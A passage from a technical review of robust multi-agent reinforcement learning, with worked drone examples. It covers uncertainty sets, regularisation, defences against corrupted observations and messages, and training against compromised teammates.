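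The paper's remedy is to derive all the scores from one environment that is worst for the team as a whole. That environment has to be the worst for every joint action, and neither environment in the table is. If both agents prepared for the second one, they would choose actions 1 and 2 and guarantee only 0.4. The theorem avoids this by assuming a rectangular set, which would also include an environment that combines the 0.4 from one with the 0.6 from the other. It also assumes that the individual scores can represent the worst case. VDN could not represent it here, because sums of individual scores would require 0.7 + 0.7 to equal 0.4 + 0.6.

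During training, the agents act in the nominal environment and adjust $Q_{\text{tot}}$ towards a target. For a total-variation set, the target is

$$y=r+\gamma\,\max_{\eta}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta-\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\eta-Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}',\bar{\mathbf{a}}')\big)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $\mathbf{h}'$ is the agents' next joint history, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}'$ contains each agent's highest-scoring next action, and $(x)_+$ is $x$ or zero, whichever is larger. A second network learns $\eta$. For the river route, the best $\eta$ is 20 and the expression in braces comes to 6, as before. The formula assumes that the lowest value of any state is zero, as for a robot that has fallen over and earns nothing more.

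Under the same assumption, the target for a contamination set is

$$y=r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}',\bar{\mathbf{a}}').$$

This is the ordinary training target with a smaller discount factor, so training against a contamination set amounts to making the team more short-sighted. The discount factor in the paper's main benchmark corresponds to a horizon of 288 steps, which a $\rho$ of 0.1 would cut to about ten.

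The benchmark is SustainGym, which simulates heating and cooling in buildings with several zones. Qu and colleagues trained each team in one environment and tested it in others. When both the climate and the season changed, the average normalised returns over five training runs were as follows.

| Training method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| Earlier robust method, trained on several environments | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
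| Total-variation set | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
| Contamination set | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |

The total-variation version beat ordinary training in all three designs, but the gain for QMIX was smaller than its standard error of about 0.05, and with VDN the earlier robust method did just as well. Qu and colleagues also chose $\rho$ by checking performance in two changed environments, which gave their method information that ordinary training didn't use. When only the season changed, the gains from the total-variation set were 0.02 to 0.05. In several cases, robust training improved performance in the training environment rather than reducing it.

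Another test, in StarCraft, added noise to the enemy positions that the agents saw. The contamination version raised the win rate when $\rho$ was small and lowered it when $\rho$ was large. The theory assumes that the agents' observations together reveal the true state, so its guarantee doesn't cover this result.

### Why the data can grow with every agent

The robust Bellman equation needs a separate distribution over next states for each joint action. Five drones with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every state, and six have a million. The algorithm in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* estimates all of these distributions, so the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents.

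Ordinary learning can avoid this by treating the other agents as part of the environment. Each agent observes where its own action leads on average and ignores what the others did. In robust learning, averaging over the others' actions before taking the worst case changes the answer. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which two equally likely joint actions lead to states worth 0 and 1, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The worst-case values of the two joint actions are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. An agent that averages first sees an equal chance of either state, and nature can then move all the probability to the bad one, which gives a value of 0.

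*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gets around the problem by changing the uncertainty set. Agent $i$'s set now surrounds the average over the other agents' policies. If the agents randomise independently, that average is

$$P^{\pi_{-i}}(s'|s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the others' actions. Each drone then has ten distributions per state to learn, and the sample bound grows with the sum of the action counts, which is 50 for the five drones. But the new set is more pessimistic. Any change that nature could make to the separate distributions averages out to a change that the new set also allows, so with the same radius the worst-case value can only stay the same or fall. In Wang's example it falls from 0.25 to 0.

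The methods so far assume that the states are few enough to list. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) extends the policy-dependent sets to very large or infinite state spaces. It assumes that each agent's averaged nominal transitions and rewards are linear in $d$ known features of the state and the agent's own action, whatever policies the others follow. The worst-case environments need not be linear. The algorithm samples at most $d(d+1)/2$ state-action pairs per agent, or 210 for 20 features, and estimates the rest by regression. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. With 100 steps, $H^9$ alone is $10^{18}$, so the result is more useful for showing how the need for data grows than for estimating how much a real project would need.

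It also requires a simulator that can start from any state and joint action. Gai and Shi's second algorithm learns from whole episodes, but it must be able to run them in approximately worst-case environments as well as the nominal one. Learning from the nominal environment alone is impossible in general, because the team may never reach the states there that nature could push it into.

Wang shows that changing the set isn't necessary for finite state spaces. His algorithm draws a batch of next states for the joint action just played, and all agents estimate their worst-case values from this batch. If the values of next states range from 0 to 20, a batch of 100 gives an average bias of at most 1 point, however many states or joint actions there are. The action sets affect the sample bound only through the largest number of actions any one agent has. But the bound rises more steeply with the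 number of steps and the desired accuracy. With ten actions per drone, ten steps worth up to one point each, a radius of 0.1 and a permitted error of one point, it is the smaller of the two bounds only with seven or more drones, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Both Wang and Gai and Shi aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a coordinator recommends actions, and no agent can improve its own worst case by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. Such an equilibrium can be a poor outcome for a team. If two drones earn 10 points by both going north, 1 by both going south and nothing by splitting up, going south together is an equilibrium, because neither drone gains by going north alone.

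### When robustness is a penalty

Many algorithms already use regularisation, which adds a term to the objective that discourages some policies. McMahan and colleagues show that, for certain uncertainty sets, a regularised game has exactly the same equilibria as a robust game.

The simplest case has one state, one step and uncertain rewards. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be two agents' action probabilities as column vectors, and $r$ the nominal reward table of agent 1. Nature adds an error table $E$ whose entries, squared and summed, come to at most $\alpha^2$. Agent 1's worst-case value is

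$$\min_{\|E\|\le\alpha}\pi_1^\top(r+E)\,\pi_2=\pi_1^\top r\,\pi_2+\min_{\|E\|\le\alpha}\pi_1^\top E\,\pi_2.$$

The last term multiplies each error by the probability of the matching joint action and adds up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it cannot fall below $-\alpha\|\pi_1\|\|\pi_2\|$. Nature reaches this limit by making each error proportional to the probability of its joint action, so

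$$\min_{\|E\|\le\alpha}\pi_1^\top(r+E)\,\pi_2=\pi_1^\top r\,\pi_2-\alpha\,\|\pi_1\|\,\|\pi_2\|.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary game with a penalty on predictability. Suppose the reward table contains 10, 9, 9 and 8, and $\alpha$ is 4. If the agents always choose the joint action worth 10, both norms are 1, the penalty is 4 and the worst-case reward is 6. If each agent chooses its action by tossing a coin, the average reward is 9 and the penalty is 2, so the worst-case reward rises to 7. Randomising helps because nature has to spread its perturbation over all four entries instead of concentrating it on one.

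The same reasoning covers uncertain transitions, but the penalty then also depends on the values of future states. On the two drone routes, the penalty was 4 points for the river and 1.8 for the streets. The equivalence also shows that the computational difficulty comes from the penalty above, which multiplies a term for one agent by a term for the other. When the penalty instead splits into a separate, suitably curved term for each player, McMahan and colleagues can solve two-player games with opposed nominal rewards in polynomial time.

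The result extends to entropy, a popular bonus for random behaviour, but the matching uncertainty set then has to change with the agent's policy. The bonus also raises the value, whereas taking the worst case over a set that includes the nominal rewards can never raise it, so the two can agree only up to a constant. An entropy bonus is therefore weak evidence that a policy will withstand any particular range of errors.

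### When the set covers a deliberate attacker

The worst-case value holds for every environment in the set, including one that a person has tampered with. Suppose a jammer gets through at random on 20% of steps and can then send the drones into any state. The next state follows the nominal model 80% of the time, so this attack lies inside both the contamination set and the total-variation set of radius 0.2. The worst-case value still holds if the jammer knows the team's policy. It also holds if the jammer reacts to what the drones have just done, because Wang proves that the robust values stay the same if nature chooses after seeing the history and the current joint action.

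But the radius limits the change at each step, and an attacker who watches the team can wait for the step where interference does the most damage. A jammer might do nothing for 99 steps, until two drones fly close together, and then cause a collision with certainty. It interferes with only 1% of the flight, but at that step it moves all the probability to the collision, which takes a radius of 1. A designer who estimated $\rho$ from the average rate of interference would choose a value too small to cover this attacker. Setting $\rho$ to 1 would cover it, but nature could then choose every next state, and the guarantee would be too pessimistic to be of much use.

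Uncertainty sets in which nature chooses before the agents draw their actions can also fail to account for an insider. In the reward example, an insider who sees how the coins land can take the full 4 points from whichever joint action comes up. The coin toss is then worth 5 and the predictable policy 6, so the penalty has led the team to choose the worse policy.

These uncertainty sets also represent falsified observations poorly. An attacker who shifts an altimeter reading leaves the transition probabilities and rewards the same as in the simulator. Two drones could therefore collide even when measurements of the wind and batteries match the nominal model.

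## What defences follow when observations or messages are corrupted?

An attacker who rewrites a radio message or falsifies an altimeter reading changes only the input a drone acts on. Defences against such attacks limit how much an agent's action can change when part of its input is false.

### How a small error lowers the team's return

A drone might climb when its altimeter reads less than 50 metres and hold its height otherwise. At a true height of 51 metres, a false reading of 49 makes it climb. A second drone flying above it has accurate sensors, but has to swerve and misses the block it was about to photograph. If the first drone had been at 80 metres, an attacker who could shift the reading by at most five metres could not have changed its action. A trained neural network has many such thresholds, often in places its designers don't know about. An attacker who has the network can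 calculate which small change to the input will cross a nearby threshold.

Lin and colleagues attacked cooperative agents in StarCraft II in 2020. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports their finding that attacking a single agent can be enough to harm a team.

Attackers can also cause damage without access to the agents' neural network. Andam and colleagues' observation-only attacker learns how the agents' observations normally relate to one another, then looks for small changes that make them inconsistent. Data from as few as 1,000 environment steps could be enough, and collecting up to 100,000 steps didn't consistently help. The attack stayed strong when it reached only half of the agents. A second attacker couldn't read anything and pushed each agent's observations in a different direction. It often did more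 damage than random noise, although the difference was small in three of the six StarCraft tasks. The return may also understate the harm. In one food-gathering task with a large attack budget, episodes became almost four times as long.

### Penalising abrupt changes of action

Bukharin and colleagues start from the idea that a policy is safer if similar observations lead to similar actions. They measure this with a Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$, which limits how fast the action probabilities can change:

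$$\|\pi(\cdot|s)-\pi(\cdot|s')\|_1\le L_\pi\|s-s'\|.$$

If no reward is larger than 1 in size and the attacker can shift each observation by at most $\epsilon$, the attack changes the policy's value by at most

$$|V^\pi(s)-V^{\tilde\pi}(s)|\le\frac{2L_\pi\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy acting on false observations. At each step, the attack can change the action probabilities by an amount proportional to $L_\pi\epsilon$. A wrong action can affect all later rewards, which contributes one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the attacker can cause a wrong action at every step, which contributes the other.

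The bound weakens quickly as the task gets longer. With $\epsilon=0.05$, $L_\pi=0.2$ and a discount factor of 0.9, values lie between −10 and 10, and the attack can change them by at most 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, values lie between −100 and 100 and the bound is 200, the full width of that range, so it provides no guarantee. This happens even though the policy hardly reacts to its input. Moving the altimeter from its lowest to its highest reading shifts at most ten percentage points of probability between actions. The result applies to a team if $L_\pi$ describes the joint policy, but that constant can be as large as the sum of the agents' own constants when the attacker reaches all of them.

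Bukharin and colleagues prove that when rewards and transitions change gradually with the state, some smooth policies are close to optimal. The closer a policy has to come to the optimum, the larger the Lipschitz constant the theorem allows, so the less smooth the policy may be. But some tasks need abrupt reactions. A drone two metres from a wall should brake hard, and a smoothness constraint that makes it brake gently could cause a crash.

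Their training method, ERNIE, adds a penalty for each agent $k$:

$$R_\pi(o_k;\theta_k)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k+\delta),\,\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k)\big).$$

Here $\theta_k$ contains the weights of the agent's network and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. For each observation, the algorithm takes several small steps towards the perturbation $\delta$ that changes the agent's behaviour most. It then adjusts the weights to minimise

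$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_k\mathbb{E}\big[R_\pi(o_k;\theta_k)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the importance of smoothness.

Suppose a drone should hold its height. With accurate readings it does so with a probability of 0.9, but the worst false reading within the budget lowers this to 0.6. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice for $D$, the penalty is 0.31. If training changes the two probabilities to 0.85 and 0.80, the penalty falls to 0.009. The drone is now much steadier under attack, but with accurate readings it makes the wrong choice 15% of the time, up from 10%.

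Training of this kind can be unstable, because the most harmful perturbation may change abruptly whenever the policy changes. ERNIE therefore calculates how the perturbation will respond to a change in the policy's weights and accounts for this when updating them. This makes the training a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's reply. The calculation needs two passes of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust a network. Bukharin and colleagues tested ERNIE with and without this step in two traffic settings, and it performed better with the step in both.

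The main experiments trained traffic-light controllers for four junctions under normal conditions and tested them under changed ones. ERNIE produced more stable rewards than ordinary training when the observations were noisy or the cars drove at different speeds than in training. Training with random noise helped against similar noise but did poorly when the speeds changed. Across ten training runs, the best policies from all methods did equally well, and ERNIE's advantage came from producing fewer bad ones. The tests of corrupted observations mostly used noise, so they are better evidence about faulty sensors than about an attacker who looks for the most harmful error.

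*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tested ERNIE for comparison with the paper's own defence. ERNIE's average win rate was 97.5% in one setting and 76.6% in another, so its protection depends on the conditions.

ERNIE's penalty offers little assurance against an attacker who exceeds the assumed budget, because ERNIE tests only perturbations of up to $\epsilon$ around the observations seen in training. For example, a drone whose actions change only slightly under any error of up to five metres may still change them sharply under an error of six.

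### Training under attack, with smoothing

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines a similar penalty with training on attacked observations. Four robots have to reach their goals on an 8×8 grid. Each robot sees a 5×5 window with three layers, which show obstacles, other robots and the direction of the goal, so its observation consists of 75 numbers, each either 0 or 1. At every step, the attacker can change each number in every robot's observation by up to $\epsilon$, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. All four robots use the same network, so they have the same weaknesses.

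The first version of the defence perturbs about 30% of the observations during training. It calculates these perturbations against a frozen copy of an ordinary policy. Ahmed had also tried attacks that kept adapting to the policy in training, but that policy soon stopped exploring and settled on nearly fixed actions. Leaving out two standard terms, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\tilde o)+\beta R_{\text{avg}}+\kappa R_{\text{worst}}.$$

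PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and $\tilde o$ stands for the partly perturbed observations. $R_{\text{worst}}$ penalises the largest change in action probabilities that a perturbation within the budget can cause, as in ERNIE, and $R_{\text{avg}}$ penalises the change caused by a random perturbation. The worst-case penalty stays at zero for the first 5% of training and then rises gradually, so that the robots can learn the task first. During training, Ahmed regularly tests the policy under attack and keeps the version that does best.

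The second version adds an idea from randomised smoothing. Take one observation, add random noise to it many times, and record which action the policy chooses each time. A smoothed policy takes the most frequent action. If that action has a probability of $p_A$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the smoothed policy keeps the same action under every perturbation whose Euclidean length is less than

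$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This is a certificate, a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, although it covers only a single action and not the return. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $p_A=0.9$, the radius $R$ is about 0.128.

Training then penalises observations with too small a margin:

$$\max\Big(0,\;m-\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]\Big),$$

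where $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up action and $m$ is the target, set at 0.2. If only two actions are in contention, reaching the target requires the same action in about 98% of the noisy copies. The penalty needs a small weight, because with a large one the robots stop exploring.

The table gives the percentage of robots that reached their goals. The 21 settings include attacks of several sizes and three types of sensor noise. The repeated search starts from five random perturbations, improves each over ten steps and uses the worst result.

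| Training | No attack | Mean of 21 settings | Worst of 21 settings | Repeated search, $\epsilon=0.2$ | Repeated search, $\epsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| Under attack | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| Under attack, with smoothing | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

The defence lowers success by less than one percentage point when there is no attack, and it adds no computation once the robots are running. In the worst of the 21 settings, the full method raises success by 75 points, but under the repeated search it raises success by only 10 or 33. The worst result for ordinary training came from a simple one-step attack with $\epsilon=0.2$. A longer search with the same budget should find something at least as harmful, yet it left 72.5% of the robots successful. The search evidently misses some of the most harmful perturbations,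 and it may miss them for the defended policies too. Ahmed doesn't claim to have found the true worst case. Each setting covers only 30 episodes, or 120 robots, and the second version's three training runs all started from the same earlier policy.

The certificate adds little to this evidence. It applies to the smoothed policy, but smoothing lowers success without an attack to about 65%, so Ahmed deploys the unsmoothed one. The certified radius is also small, averaging 0.141 for the full method. An attacker who shifts all 75 numbers by 0.2 produces a perturbation of length 1.73, more than twelve times that radius. A larger radius doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. When Ahmed applied the smoothing penalty after training instead of during it, the radius rose to 0.207, but success without an attack fell to 57.5%.

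A budget of 0.2 also excludes some obvious errors, such as a sensor reporting an obstacle in an empty cell, which changes the cell's value from 0 to 1. Ahmed's noise tests include random errors of this size, but an attacker could choose to add the one false obstacle that blocks a corridor, and the training doesn't prepare the robots for that.

### Reconstructing a suspicious message

Limits on the size of a change make even less sense for messages, because an attacker who controls a channel can replace "obstacle ahead" with "all clear". *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits the number of false messages and lets the attacker write anything in them. The paper also notes that such attacks can be hard to trace. If an attacker changes a drone's message, the drone still flies normally, so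 its teammates have no reason to suspect it.

One response is to find the false message and repair it. Xue and colleagues (2022) designed a defence against a single false message that uses two networks, a detector that picks out suspicious messages and a reconstructor that estimates what the sender originally wrote. The designer can easily train both in a simulator by falsifying messages and keeping the originals as the correct answers. For example, if three drones report a chimney and the fourth reports clear air in the same place, the detector can flag the fourth message and the reconstructor can change it to report the chimney.

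An attacker who knows about the detector will look for false messages that get past it. Xue and colleagues therefore treat training as a game between an attacker and a defender. In this kind of training, the designer trains an attacker against the current defence, improves the defence against a mixture of all the attackers found so far, and repeats both steps until new attackers gain little. The mixture includes earlier attackers because a defence trained only against the latest one may lose the ability to handle the others.

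This can make the defence hard to beat, but it doesn't prove that no better attack exists. Sun and colleagues make this objection to learned message filters in general. Reconstruction also needs enough honest messages for comparison. Two false messages that agree with each other could make an honest third one look false.

### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues' defence works without identifying the false messages. Suppose an agent receives $n$ messages, one from each teammate, and at most $C$ of them are false. During training, the agent acts on its own observations and $k$ randomly chosen messages. Once deployed, it runs the same policy on every set of $k$ messages and takes the most common action or, if actions are numbers such as speeds, the median.

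A selection is clean if it contains no false message. There are $n-C$ honest messages, so the number of clean selections is $\binom{n-C}{k}$ out of $\binom{n}{k}$. The attacker can influence all the others, and in the worst case makes them all vote for the same bad action. An action that gets more votes than that must have at least one vote from a clean selection. The condition for a safe vote is therefore

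$$u_{\max}>\binom{n}{k}-\binom{n-C}{k},$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the number of votes for the winning action.

For the median, clean selections have to form a majority:

$$\binom{n-C}{k}>\frac12\binom{n}{k}.$$

The median then lies between the lowest and highest values that clean selections produce, because there are too few corrupted selections to move it outside that range. With $k=1$, the condition becomes $C<n/2$, so more than half of the messages must be uncorrupted.

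Consider a drone in a team of nine, which receives eight messages. The table shows the largest selection that satisfies the median condition.

| False messages allowed | Largest selection | Clean selections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 35 of 56 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 of 28 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 of 8 |
| 4 | none | – |

Tolerating more false messages means each suggestion can draw on fewer honest ones. In the five-drone team, each drone receives four messages and can tolerate one false message only if it bases each suggestion on a single message.

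Suppose the drone in the team of nine chooses between climbing, holding its height and descending, with two false messages and selections of two. The attacker influences 28 − 15 = 13 pairs, so an action needs at least 14 votes for the guarantee to hold. If all 15 clean pairs vote to climb, climbing wins and meets this minimum. If they split nine to six between climbing and holding, the attacker can make descending win with 13 votes. The drone can detect that 13 votes are too few for the guarantee, but it can't determine which action would have been right.

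The guarantee also does not ensure that the winning action is the one most clean pairs voted for. If 13 clean pairs vote to climb and two vote to descend, the attacker can add its 13 votes to the two, and descending wins 15 to 13. The guarantee still holds because two clean pairs voted to descend.

Sun and colleagues prove that, if the votes satisfy the conditions at every step, the attacked agent earns at least the lowest return that the trained policy could get without an attack, given the unluckiest random selections of messages. They suggest estimating that lowest return from training runs. But an attacker could bring about the choice that has a two-in-fifteen probability under random selection, and could do so at every step. Random selection would produce that choice ten times in a row only about twice in a billion attempts, so training runs would almost certainly never show how low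 the return would then be.

For the median, the guarantee subtracts a penalty from the policy's return without an attack, $V^{\hat\pi}$:

$$\min_\nu V_\nu\ge V^{\hat\pi}-\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ are the largest differences in reward and in next-state probabilities between actions in the clean range, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. This bound also weakens over long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a $V_{\max}$ of 100, moving half a percentage point of probability between next states lowers the guaranteed value by 99 points. The clean range may also contain a bad action. If some honest messages suggest passing a chimney on the left and others on the right, the median may steer the drone into it.

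Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine agents gathering food and ten distributors managing stock, using selections of two messages. Some attackers followed simple rules, while others learned to lower the victim's reward. With one or two false messages, the voting agents earned about as much as they did without an attack. Agents without a defence earned much less, sometimes less than an agent that used no messages. Adversarial training did no better than no defence, although it had helped in Ahmed's path-finding tests. The main difference is that Ahmed's attacker could make only small changes, while here the false messages could contain anything. Voting still did best with three false messages, although the theory gives no guarantee in that case.

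The defence can reduce performance even when nobody attacks. Suppose only one drone can see a power line. Its warning appears in 7 of the 28 message pairs, so the other 21 can outvote it. Voting works when honest messages overlap, but it can discard information that only one teammate has. Sun and colleagues found that larger selections of messages improved performance without an attack but made agents more vulnerable to one.

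The computation is manageable for small teams. A drone in a team of nine runs its policy 28 times per step, but a drone that received 29 messages and selected five at a time would need 118,755 runs. It could use a random sample of the selections instead, but the guarantee would then hold only with a certain probability. If that probability were 99% at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of the guarantee holding at all of 100 steps would be about 37%. Sun and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier voting method designed for images.

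The proof also assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed, so it doesn't cover a compromised teammate that both sends the drone false messages and flies into its path.

### The choice of victim, message and moment

A count of false messages doesn't show how carefully an attacker chose them. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an attacker that knows the victims' networks and can slightly alter some of the messages that one agent receives. The attacker chooses the victim, the messages and the moment by measuring how strongly a small change in each message would affect an agent's output. Standen and colleagues tested this attack in 30 scenarios, which combined five environments, two ways of communicating and three attack frequencies. They report that it did the most damage in half of the scenarios, where it outperformed the comparison attacks by 42% on average.

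Comparing two of the simpler attacks shows the effect of timing more directly. Both altered randomly chosen messages using the same method and attacked about half of the steps. They differed only in how they chose the victim and when to attack. The results come from a simulated road network with four intersections, where up to 20 vehicles share their observations.

| Rule for choosing victim and moment | Attacked steps on which the victim's action changed | Collisions |
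|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.14 |
| Ratio of the highest to the lowest action value | 100% | 0.16 |
| Difference between the highest and lowest action values | 96% | 15.23 |

The first attack changed the victim's action every time but caused almost no extra collisions, because whether the victim stopped or went made little difference at those moments. It would have ranked as the more successful of the two attacks if success were measured by counting changed actions.

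The choice of message mattered less consistently. In one predator–prey game, attacking random messages lowered the reward from 35.6 to 20.8, and attacking the most influential ones lowered it to 17.1. In the large road network, the choice made no significant difference.

The way agents communicate also mattered. When agents shared observations, the strongest attack lowered the reward in the large road network from −28.2 to −261.1. No attack lowered it below −32.8, from −25.8 without an attack, when they used a learned code of four possible messages. These agents may have relied less on their messages, but the code also allows a simple defence. Each message is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the attacker could shift the pair by a distance of at most 1. A receiver that rounded each number to the nearer of 1 and −1 would recover every message shifted by less than 1. Rounding does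 not help when an attacker replaces one valid message with another, so defending against that again requires a limit on the number of false messages.

The voting guarantee covers every combination of up to $C$ corrupted messages, because its derivation doesn't use their content or senders. This includes the most harmful combination, which a test that corrupts messages at random can miss. The guarantee also holds whenever the attacker chooses to act, as long as the votes meet the condition at that moment.

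But the limit applies to each receiver at each step, so an attacker can exceed it by concentrating on one receiver. If nine drones all message one another, they send 72 messages per step, and an attacker who can falsify any five controls only 7% of the traffic. If all five go to the same drone, however, that drone receives five false messages and three genuine ones, and the guarantee no longer applies. A designer therefore has to estimate how many channels into a single drone an attacker could control at once, counting together any channels that share a weakness. For example, if five drones take their position from the same beacon, an attacker who spoofs it can make all five send false messages without touching the radio link.

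## What defences follow when a teammate is compromised?

A hijacked drone can send false messages, abandon its part of the town, block a route or fly straight at a neighbour. Repairing messages and smoothing observations do not help against the last three, so the team needs a policy trained with hostile teammates. The designer has to decide how many teammates may be hostile, how far their actions may depart from normal, and whether the same ones stay hostile for the whole flight.

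### When every teammate acts slightly worse

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, assume that all the other agents are hostile, but only mildly. Their method, M3DDPG, extends MADDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions such as headings and speeds. In MADDPG, each agent $i$ has a critic $Q_i$ that estimates its return from everyone's observations and actions. Agents trained in this way can do badly when the others' behaviour changes, because they have adapted to the particular partners and opponents in training. M3DDPG therefore trains each agent against the worst actions the others could take:

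$$\max_{\theta_i}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a_j,\;j\neq i}Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)\Big],\qquad a_i=\mu_i(o_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ contains the weights of agent $i$'s policy $\mu_i$, and $x$ contains all the observations. The critic's training target includes the same minimum at the next step, so $Q_i$ estimates the return if the others keep acting against agent $i$ until the episode ends.

Finding this minimum exactly is impractical for a neural network with continuous inputs, and even an approximate search at every update would take too long. M3DDPG takes a single step instead. It calculates how $Q_i$ changes with each of the others' actions and shifts the action a short distance in the direction that lowers $Q_i$ fastest:

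$$\hat a_j=a_j-\alpha_j\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|},\qquad g_j=\nabla_{a_j}Q_i.$$

Dividing by $\|g_j\|$ keeps the size of the shift constant. Without it, changes in the scale of the gradients could make training very unstable. When the budget $\alpha_j$ is zero, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG. Larger values make the policy more robust but harder to train.

The single step can miss the worst action. Suppose drone 2's critic estimates a return of 10 points if drone 4 flies straight on, 8 if it turns ten degrees right, and 11 if it turns ten degrees left, but a thirty-degree left turn would cause a collision worth −40. M3DDPG trains drone 2 to cope with the right turn, because that looks more harmful near the current heading, and leaves the collision out of training. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents explore only the locally worst situation.

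*ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) points out that the objective no longer guarantees a better worst case. The single step finds one harmful action, whose value cannot be lower than the true minimum, so training raises only an upper bound on the worst case. In the example, M3DDPG could raise the 8 to 9 while the −40 stayed the same.

ROMAX calculates a lower bound instead. The critic consists of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. ROMAX replaces each unit's exact output with a range between straight lines. For example, if a unit's input can range from −1 to 3 and is actually 1, its exact output is 1, but the relaxed unit can output anything from 1 to 1.5. Minimising over all these ranges is a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently, and the result can't exceed the true minimum because the ranges include the exact outputs. The bound can be very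 loose early in training, so ROMAX trains on a weighted average of the bound and the ordinary value. Sun, Kim and How report that it outperformed MADDPG and M3DDPG in simulated games with teams and opponents. But the bound applies to the critic's estimate of the return, and only for actions close to the ones the others currently take. If the critic hasn't learned how much a collision reduces the return, the bound will be wrong too.

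The tests of M3DDPG offer only indirect evidence about compromised teammates, because the attacker was always an opponent. In each of four simulated games, one or more cooperating agents faced a single opponent. After training, Li, Wu and colleagues froze the cooperating agents and trained a new opponent from scratch to minimise those agents' reward. M3DDPG agents earned more than MADDPG agents in all four games. The paper does report that small perturbations to teammates' actions during training could improve the policies further.

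M3DDPG is poorly suited to a team with one hijacked drone because it assumes that every teammate is hostile but can deviate only slightly. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) objected that assuming everyone else is hostile could be too pessimistic in a cooperative game. Li and colleagues, whose model of Byzantine agents appeared in the first two sections, later tested M3DDPG on fully cooperative tasks. Its policies couldn't converge with a large perturbation, so the researchers had to choose one small enough for the team still to learn to cooperate. With such a small perturbation, every teammate behaves almost normally during training, which is poor preparation for a hijacker that can turn a drone around completely.

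M3DDPG policies are also deterministic, but a team with a hostile member may need to randomise. Li and colleagues therefore advise against building their own defence on MADDPG.

### When one unknown teammate may do anything

Li and colleagues call their defence EIR-MAPPO, for "ex interim robust MAPPO". MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO, the algorithm that Ahmed used for path-finding. Li and colleagues assume that at most one agent is hostile, and that it stays hostile for the whole episode and can take any available action. The other agents update their beliefs about who is hostile as they act.

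At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws the agents' hidden types. Half of the episodes contain no hostile agent. The other half contain exactly one, chosen uniformly at random, so in a team of five drones, each would be hostile in 10% of episodes. A separate attacker policy chooses the hostile agent's actions. It is trained at the same time as the team's policy to lower the team's return.

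**The belief.** To apply Bayes' rule exactly, drone 2 would need to know how likely a loyal drone 4 and a hostile drone 4 each were to act as it just did. During a flight it has neither policy to consult. EIR-MAPPO therefore trains a recurrent network, which reads observations in sequence and carries a summary forward, to estimate the types directly. The simulator knows the correct answers. If $\theta$ is 1 for a hostile agent and 0 for a loyal one, and $p$ is the network's probability that the agent is hostile, the loss is

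$$-\theta\log p-(1-\theta)\log(1-p).$$

If drone 4 is hostile, a network that assigns this a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one that assigns it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Drone 2's policy takes the network's estimate as an additional input, so the drone can react differently to the same formation depending on how high the estimate is.

**The value of an action.** The critic has to account for the fact that the belief will change. It does so with what Li and colleagues call the robust Harsanyi–Bellman equation, after John Harsanyi, who pioneered the analysis of games in which players have hidden types. For agent $i$ with belief $b_i$, it is

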